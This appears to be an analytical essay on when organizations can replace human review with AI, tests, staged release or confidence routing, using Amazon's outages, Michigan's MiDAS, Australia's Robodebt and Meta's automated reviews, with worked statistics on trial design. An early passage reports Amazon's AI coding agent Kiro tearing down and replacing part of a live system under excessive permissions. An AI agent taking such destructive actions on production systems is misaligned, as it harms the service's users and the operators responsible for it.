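Finding out whether AI causes more outages requires the number of changes made with and without AI, and the number of incidents that followed each. A list of incidents that involved AI isn't enough, because if engineers use AI for 80% of their changes, it will appear in about 80% of incidents even if it adds no risk. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon has released no data that would let outsiders check.

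The same argument arose over an earlier incident. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) reports that in December 2025, Kiro, the AI coding assistant of Amazon's cloud business, tore down and replaced part of a live system, which knocked out a cost-reporting service in mainland China. GeekWire quotes Amazon as blaming a misconfigured role, an error that "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Even if that is true, an agent that acts quickly on excessive permissions can make such errors more frequent, though one incident can't show whether it does.

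Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Quinn, a frequent critic of the company, objects that this relies on the kind of people Amazon has been laying off. Roytburg counts about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, but many were middle managers, so we can't tell from that figure how much reviewing capacity Amazon lost. If capacity did fall, the new rules would make changes wait longer for review or leave reviewers less time for each one, unless engineers also submitted fewer changes.

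The public accounts also do not compare outages before and after the extra reviews. An organization that adds a check after an unusually bad week will probably see fewer outages afterwards even if the check does nothing, because the next week is likely to be closer to average.

### When tests can stand in for a reader

Automated tests run the code and compare its results with those someone has specified. They use almost no staff time, so they can relieve the shortage of readings. Suppose tests stop 80% of the bad proposals in the example and wrongly stop 5% of the good ones. Of 200 proposals, 95 good ones and 20 bad ones then reach the reviewers.

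| Procedure for 200 proposals | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, no tests | 80 | 25 | 200 |
| Tests, then one reading | 76 | 5 | 115 |
| Tests, then two readings in series | 61 | 1 | 196 |

Here tests do better than a second reader, since they remove four-fifths of the bad proposals that a single reader would accept, while rejecting only four good ones. The calculation assumes that tests and people err independently, so it probably overstates how many bad proposals reviewers will catch among those that pass the tests.

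Tests can replace a human reviewer only for faults that someone has thought to specify. They work well for checking that a rewritten payment routine still produces the same totals, but not for judging whether customers should be paying a particular fee. If one AI writes both the code and its tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

Some companies combine these checks and reserve people for riskier changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team uses automated verification, AI review and human approval that depends on risk. The team aims to spend less time on manual review without increasing faults or incidents. Deitke's *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (2026) describes how software that assesses the risk of each change helped Duolingo cut the time to merge from 18 hours to 12, a useful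 gain but far from tenfold. Deitke reports no increase in defects, but a defect rate can miss some of the same problems as a revert rate.

### When quick reversal can stand in for approval

According to Amazon, its systems let one team's error in the March incident have a broader impact than it should have. Organizations can limit the damage from a bad change instead of stopping it beforehand. In a staged release, for example, engineers give the change to a small share of users first, watch for problems, and undo it if necessary.

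Let f be the share of users in the first stage and q the chance that monitoring catches a bad change there. If harm is proportional to the number of users affected, the expected harm from a bad change, as a fraction of the harm without staging, is

q × f + (1 − q).

With 5% of users in the first stage and an 80% chance of detection, this is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. A false acceptance therefore does about a quarter as much harm under staged release, and κ falls by the same proportion. For example, an organization's κ would fall from 3 to 0.72. If staff have time to read everything twice, the break-even value is 0.85, so the second approval would no longer be worth having.

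The second reviewer in the example catches 75% of the bad proposals that the first one passes, which reduces harm by about the same amount. But that reviewer also stops 20% of the good ones. A staged release only delays good proposals, unless the engineers withdraw one because of a false alarm.

Most of the benefit comes from detecting bad changes. Shrinking the first stage from 5% of users to 0.1% lowers the remaining harm only from 24% to 20%. If monitoring catches 30% of bad changes, about 72% of the harm remains, κ is 2.1, and the second approval is still worth keeping. A crash or a jump in failed payments shows up within minutes, but a security hole may cause no visible trouble until an attacker finds it, and a slightly wrong calculation can go unnoticed for months. Reviewers are most useful for faults that monitoring is slow to catch, provided they can spot them.

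Reversing a change also fails when the harm is permanent. Restoring the old code doesn't bring back records that the new code deleted without a backup, or recall a confidential file it sent out. Releasing the change to only a few users first may not help much either, because leaking a master password to one user can be as bad as leaking it to everyone. Actions like these need prior approval or a technical block. Amazon's rule about access to live systems requires a human check when someone receives the power to do damage, which happens far less often than the single commands that people approve carelessly.

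High volume makes reversal harder as well. Demirer and colleagues describe each commit as a reversible change. The latest commit is usually easy to undo, but undoing it gets harder once other changes depend on it. At the output levels He and colleagues measured, a team of ten went from about 10 pull requests per working day to about 21. A fault that takes a week to surface would have about 100 later changes on top of it instead of 50. A team that relies on reversal instead of approval therefore has to find faults faster as its output grows, or release fewer changes at a time.

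## What happened when organizations let software decide with no person checking?

Benefit agencies have also let software issue decisions without prior approval, with a person reviewing a decision only if the recipient appeals. The two best-documented examples, from Michigan and Australia in the 2010s, used fixed rules rather than machine learning, so they are weak evidence about how accurate current AI is. A federal judge wrote that Michigan's system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But official reviews of both systems describe in unusual detail what can go wrong when nobody checks the decisions.

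### How Michigan's MiDAS found fraud

Staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide whether a person who had been overpaid benefits had committed fraud, meaning that they had misled the agency on purpose. The staff's questionnaire gave the facts behind the accusation and let the person answer that it had been a mistake. The staff may have been too lenient. CSG, a consulting company, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on the claimant.

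In October 2013, the agency gave much of this work to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the steps in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). If an employer's wage records didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. Not answering within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, counted as fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person said they hadn't meant to give false information. MiDAS then demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times as much. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, the system took the money from tax refunds, and the agency could then take it from wages.

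The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. MiDAS had posted the questionnaire to an online account she no longer checked because she had stopped claiming benefits.

Many of the mismatches came from what *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* calls "income-spreading". MiDAS divided a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would calculate that they had earned about $460 in every week of the quarter, including the seven in which they reported no earnings.

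MiDAS also lacked some of the evidence. It couldn't read documents that staff had scanned into a separate filing system, and some older records were lost or corrupted when the agency moved its data, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, Government Technology's reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation.

CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed and get a manager's approval if they disagreed. The agency instead let the software issue findings on its own. Kohl notes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency also laid off many of its staff.

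### What the state's review measured

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began rechecking old ones. The Associated Press (2017) reported that by January 2017 it had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and found an error rate of 93%.

The agency did not choose those cases at random. It began with findings that the computer had made alone and left those with some staff involvement for later, as it explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The 93% figure therefore doesn't apply to everything MiDAS flagged, although Kohl uses it for more than 60,000 findings. The agency gave fuller results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

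| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the other computer-only findings.

These percentages are the share of fraud findings that were wrong. They don't measure how much real fraud MiDAS missed, and the review covered only people who had never appealed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases, it would have been right to demand repayment, but wrong to add the fraud penalty.

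The gap between 85% and 44% may not all be due to having a person involved, because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. Many investigators also followed the same rules as the software, which is the extreme case of shared error when a rule is faulty. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, and that 72% of those reversals were due to averaged wages. Averaging therefore accounts for about 34 percentage points of the reversal rate and everything else for about 13. The agency reversed averaged-wage cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many didn't, so some of these people may have worked while claiming benefits.

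"Staff involvement" may not always have meant much human review. In one plaintiff's case, the agency's witness said that an examiner had found the fraud, but the system had logged the steps as automatic, and they had taken only a few seconds.

MiDAS also flagged about 27,000 cases as fraud in a year, five times the usual number, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. If only 30% of these were right, that is still about 8,000, more than the roughly 5,400 the agency used to find in total. MiDAS may therefore have caught more real fraud than staff did, while wrongly accusing many thousands more people.

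The agency had little financial reason to mind. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a fund that received the penalties grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

### Appeals as the only human check

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the person appeals and wins. In Michigan, the state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, compared with 62,784 that people never appealed, or about 7% of the two groups combined. If wrongly accused people appealed about as often as everyone else, even a nearly perfect appeal system would have left more than nine-tenths of the wrong findings in place.

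Many people didn't learn of the accusation until the 30-day appeal period had passed. The agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, but it didn't mention this in its notices. The same court noted in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* that people who phoned the collections department about the finding itself had to hang up and call another number, because the agency didn't transfer calls between its lines, and that the head of that department had no power to stop collection. Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015, FOX 17 (2016) reported.

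Appeals did more to reveal the problem than to correct it. In April 2014, about six months after MiDAS started, a judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed a "glitch" in the new system. Other judges wrote similar decisions that summer. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the software kept issuing findings for another 15 months.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme compared people's benefit records with their tax records to find overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits. When a difference remained unexplained, the welfare agency calculated a debt by averaging the income in the tax records.

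A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop working and claim benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. An expert who reported to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings through the year, which is especially unlikely for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

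Before Robodebt, staff who saw a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips before raising a debt. The scheme's first stage still had "manual intervention" in its name, but the later online version left recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, often with years-old payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some couldn't respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. As in Michigan, the agency treated a missing answer much like evidence against the person.

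*Accountability and justice* reports that, by the end, the agency had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The debts raised averaged roughly A$4,000 per person. They had no lawful basis, but some of the people had probably been overpaid, and the total doesn't show how many. The Australian figures therefore measure the scale of the scheme but don't give an error rate, which Michigan's review does because the state rechecked its findings one at a time.

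The government established a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, in 2022. In the preface to its report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She also criticizes the scheme's rushed start and how little interest officials took in whether it was legal.

Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, and the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going and the software repeated the error until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that outside checks such as the Ombudsman's office had been ineffective, according to a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

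### Meta's automated reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has more recently moved several kinds of review from people to AI. Until 2025, human evaluators did nearly all of its "privacy and integrity reviews", in which they checked whether a new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reports that internal documents obtained by NPR showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

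Under Meta's plan, a product team fills in a form and gets an immediate verdict from AI, while people still review unusual projects, according to TechRound. Current and former employees warned that AI could overlook serious risks that a human team would have caught (Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*). Meta made an exception for the European Union, where the law is stricter, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. In principle, this would allow a comparison between features reviewed by people and those reviewed by AI, but no public results show whether more harmful features have got through since the change.

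*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that scores the risk of each code change and puts it through an AI review and automated tests. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

RADAR was designed to take the low-risk changes, so those ratios don't show that it reviews better than a person. If such changes also caused a fiftieth as many incidents when people reviewed them, automation made no difference. A fair test would randomly send some eligible changes to people. Still, Meta limited which changes the system could approve and widened that limit in steps while tracking reverts and incidents. Neither benefit agency seems to have done anything similar.

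Meta has also replaced many of its content moderators, who decide whether posts break its rules. By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review, according to the Financial Times as cited in iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). In November, employees told the Guardian that the result was "a mess", saying that the AI removed posts it shouldn't have, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (both quoted in Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

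Both accounts could be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the human moderators' mistakes were in widely used languages and 10% in others. If AI cuts the first group by 20% and raises the second by 50%, total mistakes fall by exactly 13%, even though moderation gets worse for people who post in the less common languages. Meta hasn't given the breakdown by language that would settle this. Its tests also measure the model's first decision, but part of the employees' complaint is about what happens afterwards.

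### How the cases compare

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Meta's risk reviews | Meta's moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested against the old process? | No known comparison | No known comparison | No published comparison | Yes, according to Meta |
| One flaw repeated across cases? | Yes: averaging and fraud by default | Yes: averaging | Unknown | Staff report problems with nuance and language |
| Could the affected person reach a human? | By appeal, often too late | By appeal, but they had to disprove the debt | Users don't take part in the review | By appeal, which staff say has become harder |
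| Time until the flaw was visible | About 6 months | Under 2 years | Unknown | Under a year, if staff are right |
| Time until it stopped | 22 months | More than 4 years | Still in use | Still in use |

Meta's risk reviews have the weakest feedback of the four cases. Someone who gets a false bill has a strong reason to complain, but a user harmed by a new feature may never learn that it had gone through a risk review. Missed risks would also be hard to trace back to the review. The lack of known failures is therefore poor evidence that the automated reviews work.

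### Are consistent errors easier to fix?

Human caseworkers also make many mistakes. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan's staff had gone back to deciding fraud cases themselves, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of all cases. That is too high to treat the old process as a reliable standard, although it isn't the staff's error rate. People appeal the decisions they think are wrong and often bring new evidence, and some of the decisions may date from before the change. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project that helped accused claimants, granted in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) that replacing human adjudicators can be good, since computers are more consistent and cost less.

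Consistency concentrates errors without changing their expected number. Suppose 100 caseworkers each send 500 notices, and each has a 10% chance of adopting a bad rule that makes half of their notices wrong. On average, 2,500 of the 50,000 notices will be wrong, and the total will usually be between 1,000 and 4,000. A single program sending all 50,000 notices, with the same 10% chance of containing the bad rule, also averages 2,500 wrong notices, but it has a 90% chance of sending none and a 10% chance of sending 25,000.

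The program's flaw is much easier to find. If someone checks 20 random notices, the chance that all 20 are right despite the bad rule is about one in a million. For the caseworkers, who get 5% of notices wrong overall, that chance is 36%. Correcting the program also fixes every future notice, while a manager would have to find and retrain ten people.

This is a good argument for automation if someone checks a sample early and has the authority to stop the program. In Michigan and Australia, judges and tribunals saw the flaw early but could only cancel one debt at a time. The officials who could have switched the systems off had savings or penalty income to lose. A senior lawyer at the Michigan agency testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice.

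Correcting a program also does not undo the harm it has already done. Michigan was refunding $20.8 million by August 2017, two years after it turned off the automatic findings. About 3,000 people who sued waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a further $20 million (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

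## Which checks should be cut, and how can a cut be tested?

Michigan and Australia stopped having people check large classes of decisions, apparently without first comparing the new process with the old one. An organization can instead make a smaller cut and measure its effect. For example, it could drop the second human reading of cases on which a person and an AI already agree.

### A second person only for disagreements

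*The hybrid confirmation tree* analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each proposal separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the AI is right. The outcome is right if both are right, or if only one of them is and the second person sides with that one. When errors are independent, the accuracy is

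hm + [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m] × h.

In the decision tree, one person and the AI each judge a case, and a second person decides if they disagree. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, the first person and the AI are both right on 68% of cases and disagree on 29%, so the tree's accuracy is 0.68 + 0.29 × 0.8, or 91.2%. Three people deciding by majority, with the third voting only to break a tie, are right 89.6% of the time. The tree takes 1.29 human readings per case and the majority vote takes 2.32, so the tree needs 44% fewer.

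The tree's accuracy minus the majority vote's is 2h(1 − h)(m − h), where h is one person's accuracy and m is the AI's, so the tree is more accurate whenever the AI is more accurate than one person. If the AI and one person are equally accurate, the tree makes as many errors as the majority vote but needs far fewer readings.

A stricter test is whether the tree also beats the AI working alone. The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people reject it. If two people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right when they agree, so overruling the AI improves accuracy unless the AI is right more than 94% of the time. This advantage shrinks quickly if the people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. The next table keeps the same individual accuracies but applies the formula for correlated judgments from *The hybrid confirmation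 tree*. In that formula, the AI and the other people sometimes repeat the first person's judgment.

| Agreement beyond chance | Majority of three people | Tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 84.7% | 86.0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 85% |

The paper also reanalyses six sets of real decisions: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree beat the three-person majority in all six, by 2.3 points on rearrest and by as much as 10.4 points on one skin cancer set. It used 28% to 44% fewer human readings, and it also beat majority votes among 15 people.

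However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets. An organization that cared only about average accuracy on cases like these should have removed the people entirely. It might still keep them because the law or the public may expect a person to decide, or because the AI may fail on cases unlike those in the test. The tree reduces the accuracy lost by keeping people, but some loss remains. The results may also overstate the AI's advantage over people, because only the skin cancer sets used experts, while the other four used people recruited online.

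In five of the six sets, people's decisions matched each other's more closely than they matched the AI's. This supports using an AI as the second reader, although agreement includes shared right answers as well as shared mistakes.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines when an organization should remove a person who sees the AI's advice before deciding. In its model, people treat the advice as independent of what they already know. If the person and the AI have mostly different information, the AI does better alone only when it is clearly more accurate than the person. If their information overlaps heavily, the AI does better alone once it is even slightly more accurate.

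### Moving from two approvals to the tree

The accuracy figures above count both kinds of error equally. For an organization that now requires two approvals, the tree is more lenient, because it passes every proposal that both people would approve and some others. The table assumes that errors are independent and uses the earlier reviewers, who approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. The balanced AI approves 85% of good proposals and 15% of bad ones. On its strict setting, the same AI approves 60% of good proposals and 3.4% of bad ones.

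| Procedure | Bad accepted | Good rejected | Human readings per 100 proposals, if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both must approve | 6.3% | 36.0% | 175 |
| Tree with the strict AI | 7.5% | 16.8% | 142 |
| Tree with the balanced AI | 11.9% | 8.8% | 129 |

With the strict AI, the tree halves false rejections and adds just over one percentage point of false acceptances. The break-even κ is about 15, compared with 4.8 for the balanced AI. An organization should keep both approvals if its κ is above 15, but below that the tree is better. The organization can also trade one kind of error for the other by adjusting the AI's threshold, without changing its staff.

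If some of the remaining reviewers can rewrite decisions as well as veto them, their order also matters. Under the rule described earlier, the reviewer who fixes the most errors for each new one they introduce goes last.

### When the AI chooses which cases people see

The tree still needs a person to read every proposal. People would have less to read if the AI decided the cases it is confident about and sent them the rest, but this works only if the AI has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong.

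Suppose the AI with 85% accuracy judges 1,000 cases, gets 150 wrong and sends the 200 it is least sure about to people, who are right 80% of the time.

| Procedure | Errors | Human readings |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 150 | 0 |
| People decide the doubtful 200; AI is confident in 100 of its errors | 140 | 200 |
| People decide the doubtful 200; AI is confident in 50 of its errors | 90 | 200 |
| Tree | 88 | 1,290 |

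Routing does almost as well as the tree with less than a sixth of the human work when the confidence scores are informative. It achieves very little when they are poor, because nobody reviews the mistakes that get high confidence scores.

*Sem-Detect* (2026) describes software that detects AI-written peer reviews. Its average confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of reviews automatically and got 94.7% of those right, so about four in every 100 reviews would be misclassified without anyone checking them.

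*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often AI systems answered legal questions wrongly while rating their own confidence at 9 or more out of 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, did so in 6.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. A law firm whose lawyers reviewed only the answers rated below 9 would have caught none of these errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing questions between more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, on tasks ranging from factual recall to spotting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and routing by confidence raised this to only 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could not have exceeded 77.8% accuracy.

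On the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%, so handing those questions to people would have added errors. When people could see the AI's two most likely answers, they were right 38.3% of the time, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not become significantly better at the questions the AI got wrong. The participants were not specialists. A company's own experts might do better on cases where the AI is unsure, but the company would have to measure that before relying on them.

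To choose whether a person or an AI should decide a case, an organization generally needs records of how both did on the same cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that calibrated confidence scores, meaning scores that match how often the judge is right, don't in general show which of two judges is better on which cases. An exception is when a calibrated judge is completely certain, because that judge is then always right.

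An organization should also keep checking some of the cases that the AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of SNAP, the American food benefit. In the simulation, the AI can't detect some kinds of payment error. Even if it caught every other error, 21 jurisdictions would meet their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 27 if staff also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review.

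### Using confidence without handing over the decision

An organization can combine the person's answer with the AI's, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, instead of choosing between them. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, turn each judgment into a number that is positive for one answer and negative for the other, and farther from zero when the judge is more confident. A logistic regression fitted to past cases with known answers sets the weight given to each judge. The sign of the weighted total determines the decision.

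A person who is less accurate than the AI on average can still help. Suppose the person is 95% sure that a proposal is bad and the AI is 70% sure that it is good. If both are calibrated, their errors are independent, and good and bad proposals are equally common, then the person's judgment gives odds of 19 to 1 that the proposal is bad, and the AI's gives odds of 2.3 to 1 that it is good. Together, they imply a probability of about 89% that the proposal is bad. A rule based only on average accuracy would follow the AI in every disagreement, so the person's review would never change a decision.

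Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on a task in which neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models had to tell real research abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were more accurate than the scientists, but adding a scientist's judgment improved every team of models. When the method ignored confidence, adding a scientist no longer reliably helped. (On a second task, naming objects in distorted pictures, ignoring confidence did no harm.)

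Different questions were difficult for the scientists and the models, and both were more accurate when they were more confident. Xu and colleagues' AI was not more accurate when it was more confident. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models because a person can add little to a much better model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so it is uncertain whether the same scientists would improve a current model's answers.

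### Running the old and new processes together

A fair test of any cut, like confidence weighting, needs cases that both the person and the AI have judged. An organization can collect them by running the new process alongside the old one while the old one still makes the decisions. If the two disagree on 5% of 10,000 proposals, experts need to investigate only those 500 to learn which process makes fewer errors, because the other 9,500 add the same number of errors to both totals. The experts should not know which process approved a proposal, or they may favour the one they trust.

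A side-by-side run can't show how the first reviewer will adjust once no colleague looks at the same proposals. The organization therefore needs a second stage in which the new process makes real decisions on randomly assigned proposals, as MASAI did with women's scans. If managers choose the proposals, they will probably send the easy ones to the new process.

Sometimes it makes more sense to randomize reviewers than proposals, because a reviewer who works under both procedures may carry habits from one to the other. Randomizing reviewers requires a larger trial. If each reviewer handles 100 proposals and 1% of the variation in errors comes from differences between reviewers, the trial needs about twice as many proposals as it would if proposals were randomized.

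### Rejected proposals leave no outcome

An organization's records contain outcomes mostly for the proposals it accepted. Nobody learns whether an applicant refused by a bank would have repaid the loan, or whether a code change blocked by a reviewer would have failed.

This gap is a particular problem when an organization wants to remove a reviewer, because it needs to know how the proposals that reviewer stopped would have turned out. Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive, 10% of them bad, and the two reviewers from the earlier example work in series. The second reviewer stops about 163 proposals, of which 144 are good and 19 are bad, but the records show only the total. If the second reviewer had stopped only the 19 bad proposals, the layer would be worth keeping even if it were very expensive. Because it also stops 144 good ones, it is worth keeping only if accepting a bad proposal does at least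 7.7 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

Testing an AI on old records has the same problem. The records can show which accepted proposals the AI would have stopped and whether it would have been right, but not what would have happened if the AI had accepted proposals that people rejected.

An organization can learn how rejected proposals would have turned out by letting a small random share of them through, where the possible harm is tolerable. A lender might approve one in ten of the small loans its second reviewer refuses, and count each result ten times to estimate the total for all refusals. This estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. If 2 of 16 such loans go bad, the number of bad loans among all 163 refusals could be anywhere from about 3 to 62.

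Releasing a random tenth of rejected commands is too dangerous when they might delete a database. Engineers can instead run these commands in a copy of the system, and other organizations can ask experts to judge a random sample of rejections. Expert opinion is a weaker standard than a real outcome because experts may share the reviewers' mistakes. The audit should also cover accepted proposals, since many false acceptances go unnoticed.

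### How many cases a test needs

The usual formula for comparing two error rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of cases each procedure must handle:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Change to detect | Cases per procedure |
|---|---|
| False acceptances rise from 1% to 1.5% of all proposals | 7,700 |
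| Severe failures rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 proposals | 235,000 |
| Acceptance of planted bad proposals rises from 6.25% to 15% | 190 |

The trial must also establish whether each of those 7,700 proposals was good or bad, which may cost more than reviewing them did.

Running both processes on the same proposals greatly reduces the number of proposals a test needs. If 0.7% of all proposals are bad ones that both processes accept, 0.3% are bad ones that only the old process accepts, and 0.8% are bad ones that only the new process accepts, about 3,450 proposals are enough to detect the rise in accepted bad proposals from 1% to 1.5% of the total. A trial with two separate groups would need 15,400.

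Planting known mistakes, as Anthropic did in its trial of permission requests, helps even more, because the experimenters don't have to wait for rare bad proposals. But planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. They also make mistakes more common, which may make reviewers more alert than usual, so the experimenters should plant them sparingly.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people checking whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when the defendant doesn't respond. With the assistant, people were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. But so few cases had defects that, for some requirements, the apparent change in how many defects people caught was only one or two cases. The trial is good evidence that the assistant saves time, but it leaves open the main safety question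 of whether the assistant changes how often people accept defective cases.

A trial that finds no significant rise in errors may have been too small to detect one, so the organization should set a non-inferiority margin (the largest increase in errors it would accept) in advance, as the MASAI trial did. If a false acceptance does eight times as much harm as a false rejection, and the cut prevents four false rejections per 100 proposals, it should add at most 0.5 false acceptances per 100, not counting the staff time saved.

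### Rare disasters and applicants who adapt

An organization that audits 10,000 decisions and finds no disasters can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If it makes a million decisions a year, that still allows up to about 300 disasters a year. Where a single failure could ruin the organization or kill someone, average error rates from a trial are a poor reason to remove a check. The organization can keep the check for those decisions and test the cut on the rest.

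A short trial also tends to end before applicants and their brokers learn what the new process accepts. Suppose a lender's software passes 5% of bad applications during a three-month trial. Brokers then discover which wording gets a weak application through, and a year later the software passes 15%. The 5% figure was accurate during the trial, but a lender that planned around it would underestimate later errors.

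One safeguard is to keep a small trial running indefinitely. An organization that handles 500,000 proposals a year, for example, can send a random 1% through the old process and compare the results with those from the new process. The 5,000 cases are enough to detect a rise in false acceptances from 1% to 1.5%, if the organization can establish the outcomes in both groups. Reviewing these cases also keeps some reviewers in practice.

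### Do reviewers lose their skill?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel and missing one is a false acceptance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres where doctors began using AI that marks suspicious spots. The study covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

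The study compared two periods without randomizing, so something else may have changed between them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

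A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The raw counts are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible.

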